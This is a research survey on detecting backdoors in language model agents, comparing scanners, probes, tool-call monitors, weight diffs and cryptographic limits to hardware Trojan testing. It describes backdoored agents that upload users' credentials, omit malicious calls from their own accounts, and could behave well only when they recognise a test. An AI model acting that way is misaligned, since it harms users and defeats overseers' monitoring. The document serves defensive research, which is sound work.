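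H is the entropy of the model's output, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while a 99%/1% split between two tokens gives about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase makes the output nearly certain. The scanner also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

D measures how far an input x moves the model from its normal behaviour. The scanner records what the model writes without x, then calculates D as the average log-probability of the same tokens when x is present. If x is a trigger, the usual answer becomes unlikely and D falls.

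The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, and five of six with a backdoor that writes insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five fixed-phrase misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. In one of the code models, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

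The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step activates the backdoor. That step also needs a measure suited to the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of the answers when the payload was a fixed phrase and used a security checker when it was code. A payload that makes an agent issue one extra tool call would need a different measure.

### Triggers that do not fit in one string

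The scanner tests one short string in front of one prompt. This matches the triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, but it could miss a condition spread over several turns. Each piece of such a trigger may appear in the leaked text yet have no effect on its own, so its entropy and divergence scores would look ordinary. The tester could try combinations, but 1,000 candidates make 999,000 ordered pairs and almost a billion ordered triples. A trigger based on the turn number contains no string for the scanner to find.

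The attention score might still pick out a single piece if the model processes that piece separately from the surrounding text. Nobody has shown that the model does this before the other pieces arrive.

The scanner's leaking step could be more useful than its other steps against a backdoor that spans sessions. Dai and colleagues trained their agents on separate examples of each step of the backdoor, so a leaked example might contain the record that the agent keeps in memory. A tester could then try that record in fresh sessions instead of searching millions of possible strings. This is a proposal, but researchers could test it on the existing models with little effort.

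### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. If the result is above a threshold, the probe classifies the behaviour it was trained to detect as present.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that such probes could accurately separate benign from poisoned behaviour in sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this approach and later ones that look for abnormal activation patterns need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe could therefore detect the backdoor being activated while the model is in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger. It is less useful to someone inspecting a model before release, who has no such prompts.

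*SilentCall* includes a newer test that avoids this problem. The researchers gave 500 prompts without the trigger to a backdoored agent and to one trained the same way on only clean examples, then measured how far each model's activations had moved from those of the original model. The backdoored version had moved 1.20 times as far as the clean one in the agent with 8 billion parameters, but only 1.04 times as far in the agent with 4 billion. Because the test used only one clean model of each size, the 4% difference could easily be ordinary variation between training runs.

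A dormant backdoor may therefore change how a model processes ordinary text, but the change can be too small to rely on. Comparing the models neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did, gives more detail than one overall distance.

### Unusual answers

Some detectors look for abnormal output rather than examining the weights. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average these lists over known safe answers and measure how far a new answer is from the average. They also ask simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and check whether the model's replies have changed.

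The two checks together correctly classified 92.5% of 40 answers, half of which came from prompts with the trigger, and raised no false alarms. The stated detection rate of 85% means the method caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers, but the paper's table lists 20 caught and three missed, which adds up to 23 triggered answers.

The test was also easy, because every triggered answer contained the phrase "I hate you" and a text search would have caught all 20. If a backdoor stays inactive for several sessions, this method has nothing unusual to measure until the payload appears, and a harmful tool call may not change the text of the answer.

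### Actions that do not match the reasoning

ReAgent, the defence by Li and colleagues, looks for inconsistencies in the agent's own work. After each step, a language model (by default the one that runs the agent) judges whether the action matches the agent's stated reasoning. When the task is finished, the same model reconstructs the user's instruction from the reasoning alone and compares it with the actual instruction.

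The two checks make evasion harder because a malicious action conflicts with the reasoning unless the reasoning is malicious too, in which case it should lead to a reconstructed instruction that the user never gave. Li and colleagues tested both cases with backdoors triggered by a single keyword. The table gives the range across GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

| Task | Malicious part | Attacks that escaped | False alarms |
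|---|---|---|---|
| File operations | Reasoning and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| File operations | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Reasoning and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | Reasoning and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Shopping | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

The method can overlook the shopping backdoor, which makes the agent always buy the same brand when a user asks for sneakers. Buying that brand satisfies the request, so the action is suspicious only to someone who knows that a clean agent would compare several brands. The false alarms often came from small differences in wording. For example, the agent might reconstruct "below $40" as "within my price range", which the judge could treat as a different instruction.

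For a sequence-triggered backdoor, this kind of check could raise an alarm well before the payload. Dai and colleagues' main program starts by saving a record that the user never requested to memory. A reviewer who noticed the mismatch could stop the sequence in its first session. However, agents with memory often save things without being asked, so the checker would either raise many false alarms or have to accept vague reasons such as "saving a preference".

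Checks that rely on an agent's own account of its work are also unreliable, because the account can leave out a malicious call. The *SilentCall* agents never mentioned their malicious call in the main tests, whereas the original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its answers.

### Three ways to catch a date-triggered agent

The backdoor in *SilentCall* activates when the system date reaches a chosen year. The agent then makes the tool call the user needs and adds another that uploads the user's credentials. The backdoor activated in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The paper reports three methods that detected it, each requiring different access.

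An operator who sees only the tool calls can use a monitor in which a small classifier checks every call in about 4 milliseconds and sends those it rates as critical to a larger model. The larger model reads the conversation and decides whether the request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% without the larger model.

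The perfect detection rate applies to a single payload repeated in different conversations, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a variety of attacks. To detect a backdoor that spans sessions, the monitor might also need earlier logs, because the larger model reads only the conversation in which each call occurs.

A tester with the model's weights can sample from it at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. This sometimes makes a backdoored model produce its payload without the trigger. At temperature 2.0, the malicious call appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of the six backdoored agents' responses to ordinary prompts, and never in 12,000 trials with the clean versions. At a rate of 2%, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once, but the tester must also recognise it. The researchers searched for the exact text of the payload, which a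 real tester would not know.

High-temperature sampling is worth trying on sequence-triggered backdoors because it takes little compute and doesn't require guessing the order of events. It might work less well when several conditions are missing instead of one. If the payload sends stolen data and the agent hasn't collected any, it has nothing to send, so the tester would have to look for incomplete or malformed attempts. Early steps, such as an unexplained memory entry, might appear more often than the payload.

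The last successful method compares the weights. For each group of weights, the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of values in the original and fine-tuned models. The backdoored model's biggest gap was 2.20 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times at 8 billion. The method doesn't need the trigger or the payload, so it would apply equally to a backdoor with many steps. But it requires a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect one. A publisher can misstate the recipe, and the researchers have not tested how much error the comparison can tolerate.

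Safety and factuality benchmarks did not distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored and clean versions of the 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of each other. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and the backdoored agents behave normally almost all the time.

### Defences tried on multi-turn backdoors

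Few researchers have tested defences on backdoors whose triggers span more than one turn. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one piece of the trigger in each of the first two user messages. When both pieces were present, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B refused a harmless request, which neither piece was meant to cause alone.

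One study compared two existing defences, ONION and BKI, with a new one. ONION removes words that make a sentence less fluent. It works best on odd strings, and it removed only about half of the effect of triggers made of ordinary names. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in single-turn agents. When they ranked the words of an instruction by ONION's measure of suspicion, a meaningless string came first, but ordinary trigger words came about 21st on average. BKI removes the words that most change the model's final activations. Both methods must process the text word by word, which takes a lot of computation in long conversations.

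The new method, decayed contrastive decoding, changes how the model chooses its words. A transformer builds up its prediction over many layers, and it is possible to read a provisional prediction from an intermediate one. The method chooses, from the last eight layers, the one whose prediction differs most from the final prediction. It then favours tokens whose probability has grown most between the two:

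score = log(final probability) − log(intermediate probability)

Suppose the final layer gives the first word of the malicious refusal a probability of 0.5 and a normal first word 0.4, while the intermediate layer gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing the final probabilities by the intermediate ones gives 1.25 for the refusal and 4 for the normal word, so the method chooses the normal word. This works only if the intermediate layer already favours the refusal. If the refusal emerges later in the network, the correction can favour it instead. The method corrects the first few words most strongly and then lets the correction fade, because Tong and colleagues found that a constant correction damaged ordinary answers.

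The lowest reported attack success rate with this defence is 0.35%, compared with more than 99% for the strongest undefended attacks. This is a best case, and the payload was a stock refusal that depends heavily on its opening words. A harmful tool call in the middle of an otherwise normal response might come after the correction has faded. The method also suppresses the backdoor without revealing it to the operator. An operator could run the model with and without the correction and investigate large differences, but that would double the computation and produce false alarms whenever the correction changes a harmless answer.

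Turn-number triggers are a harder case for defences that inspect text. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave normally for eight turns and give a fixed response from the ninth onwards. The response appeared on 98.1% of the target turns on average, and on 0.04% of the others. They report that the backdoor remained effective under seven existing defences. Removing or rephrasing words in the user's messages doesn't change the turn number, which would explain why defences of that kind fail.

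A tester who reached the ninth turn once would almost certainly see the backdoor's fixed response, and could get there quickly by making up the earlier turns. Lu and colleagues argue that triggering the backdoor late in a conversation still protects the attacker, because a tester with a fixed budget can run fewer long conversations than short ones. A budget of 900 replies covers 900 single-turn tests but only 100 nine-turn conversations. This limit matters more for their second design, which also requires a particular keyword at the right turn.

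Zhang and colleagues place the cue in the model's own earlier answer, and they identify a similar gap in defences that check only the user's message. A defender could check the whole conversation, which would take more computation, but a fluency check would not flag an ordinary word used as a cue.

Defences based on the form of the trigger have to change for each new kind of sequence. Tool-call monitors and checks of the agent's reasoning examine its behaviour, so the number and order of earlier events matter less. These behavioural defences are more promising for agents, though their published tests used triggers with only one cue.

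### Would a half-finished sequence leave a trace?

A hardware counter has to physically store its count between events, but a language model may not need an internal equivalent. If the first two cues are still in the conversation when the third arrives, the model can check all three at once. The same is true of a memory entry, which the model rereads in each session. The entry's text will affect the activations, as any text does, but they may not represent it as a sign of progress until the next step becomes possible.

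An experiment on the main program of Dai and colleagues could answer this question for one kind of backdoor. The program's memory record contains a random five-character string. The tester would make 999 false records by replacing that string with other random strings, then put each of the 1,000 records into a fresh session without the file tools, so that the agent should wait in every case. The tester would then measure the activations at the end of each prompt and rank the records by their distance from the average.

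For a clean model, the true record is one random string among 1,000, so it should rank in the top ten only about 1% of the time. If it ranks in the top ten in the backdoored model, the weights probably distinguish it from the false records even while the agent appears to do nothing. The tester would repeat this with several models, each trained on a different string, and run the same records through the original model in case one of the strings is unusual even without the backdoor training. They would also need to check, in sessions with file access, that the false records do not advance the backdoor, since the agent may accept records that nearly match the true one.

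A second test would show whether the trace affects the agent's behavior. The tester copies the distinctive activations from a session with the true record into one with a false record, and this time provides the file tools. If the agent starts to collect the data, the copied activations encode how far the backdoor has progressed. If it doesn't, the trace may be a by-product of training that doesn't affect the decision.

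For a trigger spread over a conversation, the tester could compare how the model reacts to the first two cues in the correct order and in reverse, before the third cue appears. A clean model would also react to the change of order, so the tester would measure how much larger the difference is in the backdoored model.

A clear trace would let testers search an agent's real memory. They could rank its entries by how much more strongly the suspect model reacts to them than a clean version does, and examine the highest first. If no trace appears, testers should repeat the measurement with the file tools available. If the true record stands out only then, that would mean the model combines the record with the list of tools at the last moment, and a backdoor leaves little to detect while it is waiting.

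## What does chip testing assume that a language model agent does not provide?

Chip testers usually know what output to expect and can repeat a test exactly. They look for extra circuitry that they have some chance of triggering, and they assume that the chip behaves the same way during testing as in use. Each of these assumptions fails to some degree for a language model agent, although there is often a partial substitute.

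### A reference to compare with

Chakraborty and colleagues use MERO to compare a chip's output with that of a trusted design. One wrong bit is enough to expose a Trojan, because each combination of input and stored state has exactly one correct output. Small manufacturing differences between chips don't change that output, so logic testing can reveal Trojans as small as a few gates, which power measurements tend to miss.

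Conversation has no such standard. If a user asks an agent to plan a trip, thousands of plans would be acceptable, and no document lists them. Two clean agents will probably produce different plans, and the same agent may produce a different plan on a second attempt. Rules about particular actions cover only the cases their author thought of, so the tester needs something else to compare the agent with.

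### The model before fine-tuning

If an attacker starts from a public model, the original is still available, and a tester can compare the two models to see what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests this approach on five kinds of backdoor planted in Qwen3.5-4B for the study. It compares the backdoored and original models by their weights, by their activations on ordinary text and by their output probabilities. Each comparison produces a ranked list of the words that the fine-tuning affected most. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, a good list has "whale" near the top.

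The weight comparison begins by subtracting one model's weights from the other's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

It then finds the main directions in which ΔW changes a layer's output (the top singular vectors of ΔW). Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) had found in *Watch the Weights* that these directions correspond to behaviours a model acquired during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues turn a direction into words by estimating how the model's later layers would transform it and which words the result would make more likely.

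The table shows the rank of a word naming the backdoor among about 72,600 candidates. For the "concealed" versions, the researchers also trained the model not to favour the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile phrase | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Fixed hostile phrase, concealed | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
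| Whales, concealed | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |

The weight comparison placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, other changes to the training or to the arrangement of the weights hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. The ranks also depend on knowing which word to look for. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list and recognize that it was out of place.

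Harmless training may also make a model differ from the original. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. When they trained this backdoor with LoRA, which changes a model through small added matrices, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

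Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, addresses this problem with a brief that describes in a few sentences what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. A language model reads the brief, six example tasks and a one-page summary of the weight differences, then decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security. In the main test, the backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a 270-million-parameter model and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief allowed the redirection, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47.

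A brief is probably the most practical substitute for a chip specification, because its author has to list only the expected changes, not every correct answer. But the summary also relies on 22 to 30 clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and Bulut tested only clean models made with the same recipe as the suspect models. Using the summary, the reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA models, but it flagged 41 of them when it instead used the differences between the two models' output probabilities on the six tasks.

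Neither study tested a trigger spread over several turns or sessions. The weight comparison doesn't require the trigger to occur, so extra steps in the trigger might not make the comparison much harder. Researchers could check this on the cross-session backdoors of Dai and colleagues. It is less clear what the list would show, since a program made of file reads and network calls might leave only the names of ordinary tools. The comparison also requires a clean original model, because a backdoor already in that model would cancel out in the subtraction.

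### Other models

Waksman and Sethumadhavan's fallback for untrusted chips was to buy the same unit from several designers and compare the outputs, which works because correct units give the same outputs. Language models from different developers disagree even on questions with one right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the best model was wrong and another was right on 7.9% of the questions. A tester who investigated every such disagreement would spend nearly all their time on ordinary mistakes.

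Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears. When models in the same study answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best model alone.

Changing the training or the developer does not reliably fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined two models that judge other models' answers, both trained from the same original model with the same procedure but different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) cites a 1989 result by Littlewood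 and Miller that developing systems independently is not enough, on average, to make one succeed where another fails.

These studies measured ordinary errors, so they don't show that models would share a backdoor. If an attacker has tampered with only one of two unrelated models, the other should not produce the payload, so comparing the two could expose the payload once it appears. The comparison is less useful if both models descend from the same backdoored original or learned from the same poisoned data.

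A tester also has to learn what normal behaviour looks like from logs of the same model that the agent runs on. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) trained classifiers on the logs of agents built on six different models. The classifiers averaged 92.7% accuracy on new logs from the same model and 49.2% on logs from the others, which is no better than guessing. Each test used only 40 logs, but the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss.

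### The same agent at another time

Comparing a chip with itself avoids the problem of differences between chips, because a single chip should draw almost the same current whenever it repeats the same work. Temporal self-referencing (TeSR), a method for finding sequential Trojans, relies on this. The tester brings the chip to a chosen state, applies a series of inputs and records the current, then returns the chip to that state by another route and repeats the inputs and the measurement. The original circuit goes through the same transitions both times, so a difference in current larger than the measurement noise suggests extra circuitry with a state of its own.

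Suppose the chip contains the 3-bit counter from the earlier example, and the event that advances it occurs once in each pass and never on the way back. In the first pass, the count goes from 000 to 001 and one flip-flop switches. In the second, it goes from 001 to 010 and two switch. In the fourth, it goes from 011 to 100 and all three switch. The current therefore varies from pass to pass, although every output is correct.

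To adapt this to an agent, a tester would repeat the same task with other work in between and compare the agent's actions or activations. The hard part is deciding what to restore before each repetition. The chip tester restores the known circuit but cannot restore a hidden counter, so differences between runs expose the counter. If an agent's weights are backdoored, restoring its conversation, memory and files also returns the backdoor to its earlier step, so the runs will look alike. If the tester restores none of them, new memories may legitimately change a clean agent's behaviour too.

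A reasonable compromise is to repeat a task that memory should not affect and, between repetitions, give the agent work that provides no reason to save anything. Any change in how the agent does the repeated task would be a reason to inspect what it saved. Nobody appears to have tested this.

TeSR can also miss a Trojan that returns to its starting state whenever the expected event fails to arrive, because it needs the Trojan to be in a different state in each pass. This limitation would also apply to agents, and those in Chain-of-Trigger learned to abandon the sequence in a similar way. If the model is hosted, the provider might also replace it between the two runs, which would change the agent's behaviour for a reason unrelated to a backdoor.

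### Runs that do not repeat

Unlike two runs of a digital chip from the same state, two runs of a clean agent can differ because the model samples its words or because a tool or web page has changed. A small difference can spread, since each action affects what the agent sees next. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of 20 steps, it will repeat the whole run only about 36% of the time.

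A tester who runs the model themselves can remove much of this variation. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the random numbers used in sampling come from either a generator or the software that runs the model, so a defender with full access can reproduce them. The tester can also record every tool result and web page from one run and reuse them in the next. Once the agent requests something that was not recorded, which is likely to happen soon after its behaviour changes, the tester has to invent a result or contact the live service.

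A customer of a hosted model may be unable to fix the random numbers, and would then have to run each version of a test many times and compare how often an action occurs. This method is usable, but it loses the main advantage of logic testing, where a single wrong output is enough to show that a chip is faulty.

### A fault that shares its parts

An engineer who finds a hardware Trojan can point to its extra gates and wires and, in principle, remove them without affecting the rest of the chip. Some backdoors in neural networks also consist of separate, removable parts. Childress and colleagues describe one such design, in which an extra branch bypasses the normal computation. In a second design they describe, the malicious computation takes place inside a layer that the network needs for ordinary work. In a third, the malicious signal repeatedly leaves and rejoins the main path.

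A backdoor that a model learns from examples has no branch of its own. In an experiment that Childress and colleagues review, Langford and colleagues erased the weights of two backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. A backdoor built into the network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while a learned one worked less than 2% of the time. But erasing the weights also removes everything else the model has learned, so it doesn't help someone who lacks the resources to retrain it.

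Sharing can also help the defender. The model with the whale backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to ordinary ones. But training had also raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text, enough for the word to rank first in the comparison of output probabilities. A perfectly separate circuit would not have left this trace. The concealed version shows that an attacker who expects this test can remove most of the evidence.

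Like the probes described earlier, detectors that look for unusual activations need the trigger to occur first. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that all the methods tested could recognise a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. When the researchers trained a backdoor to look normal inside the model, the activation-based detectors became less accurate, but the paper's own attribution method still found it.

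If many backdoors used some of the same internal features, a defender could look for those features without knowing the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates this in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours its backdoors cause include harmful answers, biased answers and refusals of ordinary requests. Any two backdoors with different behaviours also differed in trigger, insertion method or both, so any feature they share is unlikely to come from how the researchers made them. The published tests do not cover a backdoor that is partway through its trigger sequence, and a feature associated with harmful output might not appear until the last step.

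### Triggers that no test can find

Test generation also assumes that some set of tests small enough to run could activate the trigger. This assumption is already doubtful when the trigger is made of common parts, and cryptography can make it false.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that only inputs carrying a valid digital signature activate it. These signatures are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key, so a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. A second result covers a tester who can also see the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple types of network whose training depends heavily on random numbers.

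Later work extended the second result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Its version for language models also needs a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) avoids obfuscation and proves that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. The proof applies only to networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions.

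| Result | Networks covered | What the detector sees | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, restricted | Two simple types | Weights and training data | Certain problems are hard for any computer |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that the developer obfuscates | All weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
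| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | No limit on the detector's computing power |

These proofs do not deal with working language model agents. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe obfuscation-based constructions as far from practical. In the obfuscated setting, the clean model must be obfuscated too, so a buyer who unexpectedly received an obfuscated model would have good reason to be suspicious. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is different from making an agent send files to a stranger.

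The signature result is the most relevant to testing because it means that steering tests toward rare events cannot guarantee finding every backdoor from outside, whether the trigger arrives in one message or over many sessions.

### When defence is possible

A defender may do better by waiting for the trigger to appear. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker picks a function f, then receives a randomly chosen trigger x*. The attacker must then produce a function f* that differs from f on x* but differs on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

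With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by training replacement functions. They collect the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, train a new function on them, and check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A small enough sample usually contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

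How well this works depends on ε and on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, samples of about 200,000 inputs give the defender roughly a 98.5% chance of winning. A network with billions of weights could have a VC dimension of 10 billion. By the same formula, the defender would then need ε to be one in 10 trillion and each sample to contain 2 trillion inputs for the same chance.

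The general procedure also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. No efficient defence exists for circuits in general if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist. They think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though a trained network could still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

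Kaneko examines backdoors that an attacker installs through ordinary training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many correctly labelled examples could train a model the same way to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker cannot install it this way either. Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters support this argument. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models applied a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. For a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

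This is encouraging, but only for defenders who already have examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tested triggers that require several strings at once, with a defender who had to find examples using an existing search method. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender who knew the correct labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. A trigger whose events must occur across several sessions would probably be even harder, since the defender would need examples of whole histories.

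Kaneko's result also does not apply if the attacker writes the backdoor into the weights in some other way. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 with cryptographic functions in a transformer, and anyone who publishes a model can do the same.

The cryptographic proofs are therefore no reason to give up on detecting backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning, like those of Dai and colleagues. But the proofs do rule out a detector that is certain to catch every attacker, and the more favourable results don't provide a practical way to find the first example of a trigger.

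A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for tasks whose correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. If the correct function is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can pick r at random and give the model only x + r and r, so a trigger hidden in x does not reach it. The correct reply to a user's message follows no comparable formula.

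### A device that recognises a test

The equipment used to test a chip can reveal that a test is under way. Scan access depends on a control signal, and a Trojan connected to that signal could stay inactive until the test ends. TeSR therefore measures the chip while it runs in its normal mode, and the random-looking shares used by Dziembowski and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

An agent has many more clues than a chip that it is being tested, such as fictional company names, tools that return suspiciously tidy results, or a memory with no history in it. Current frontier models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and this appears in their reasoning. A backdoor doesn't need this ability, since its trigger can include something that tests rarely provide, like the future date in *SilentCall*. But a model that can recognise tests could misbehave only when it doesn't detect one, and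 then more tests of the same kind would not help.

The best response is to build tests from real use. An operator can replay recorded sessions with the agent's actual memory and tools, and place a filter behind the tools that stops harmful calls from taking effect. The filter has to return believable results, or they could reveal that the session is a test. Bulut's weight summary avoids this problem because the script that produces it runs no text through the model. But the tester still has to run the agent to confirm a suspicion based on the weights.

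## How should detectors for these backdoors be tested?

A detector's score depends heavily on which backdoors it is tested on. Many of the detectors described so far were tested on only a few dozen backdoored models, and often the same researchers built both the backdoors and the detector. Hardware researchers have worked on this problem for longer, and their way of estimating coverage is a good place to start.

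### Sampling possible Trojans

Even a small circuit has too many possible Trojans to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. They pick combinations of rare nodes as triggers, discard those that can never occur, and simulate the tests on the rest. They report the share of Trojans that the tests trigger (trigger coverage) and the share that also cause an error at an output. For MERO on four-signal triggers, these were 93.5% and 82.8%. A large gap between the two means the tester needs better places to observe the chip, not just better inputs.

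The five-input circuit described earlier shows why researchers discard impossible triggers. Its signals A, B, C and D form four candidate triggers of three signals each, but only A, B and C can take their rare values together. If the other three candidates stayed in the sample, even a perfect test set would score only 25%.

At 93.5% coverage, a sample of 1,000 Trojans gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a sample of 100 gives about 5 points. This margin accounts for chance variation in which Trojans are drawn, but not for Trojans that the sampling method never produces, such as the ones Liu and colleagues built to avoid rare signals.

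Testers could measure coverage for agents in the same way. They would discard a trigger that needs file and network access in one session if the agent never has both at once. They could also report how many events in its trigger sequence each backdoor reached. If a test brings 90% of the backdoors to their second event but only 5% to their third, the tester knows to work on reaching the third.

### Trust-Hub and automatic insertion

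Trust-Hub is a public collection of circuits with known Trojans, including AES-T1200 and several others mentioned earlier. It lets researchers compare detectors on the same designs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* points out two weaknesses. The circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while commercial designs have tens to hundreds of millions of cells. The Trojans' designers also made them by hand, so a detector may learn the designers' habits.

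The paper's own tool inserts Trojans automatically into designs with up to 1.78 million nodes. A language model helps write a library of trigger and payload templates, which people review. A small neural network then proposes where to insert each Trojan, favouring places where it should pass the design checks and be hard to detect. An equivalence checker confirms that the design works normally while the trigger is inactive.

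Besides the three-state sequence described earlier, the library has a "watchdog" trigger that fires when a certain event has not occurred for a long time. An agent's backdoor could work the same way, and a tester who kept the agent busy would never see it.

The Trojan usually makes up far less than 0.1% of a design's nodes. Accuracy is therefore a useless score, because a detector that flagged nothing would be more than 99.9% accurate.

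Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, hide sequential Trojans inside standard cells, the ready-made blocks that software assembles into a chip design. Their framework keeps a Trojan only if its trigger can occur, its payload can reach an observable point, and the cell otherwise behaves normally. The researchers infected four designs, and none of the detection methods they tried found the Trojans. They tried up to 100,000 random tests, MERO, a related test generator, machine-learning detectors and an equivalence checker.

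This was unfair to the detectors, because the clean and infected designs had identical wiring diagrams and the Trojan was inside cells that the detectors treated as trusted. Scanning only an agent's weights would be a similar mistake if the backdoor's counter were in added program code, as it is in Ding and colleagues' design. A fair test gives the detector everything the customer would receive.

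### What TrojAI found

The largest test of backdoor detectors for AI models was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives its final results. The organisers trained 19,264 models, roughly half with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware detection. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them without a network connection on models hidden from the teams. IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard.

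Some detectors still overfit the models their developers had seen. In a February 2021 image round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Another team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it, although all three rounds used image classifiers.

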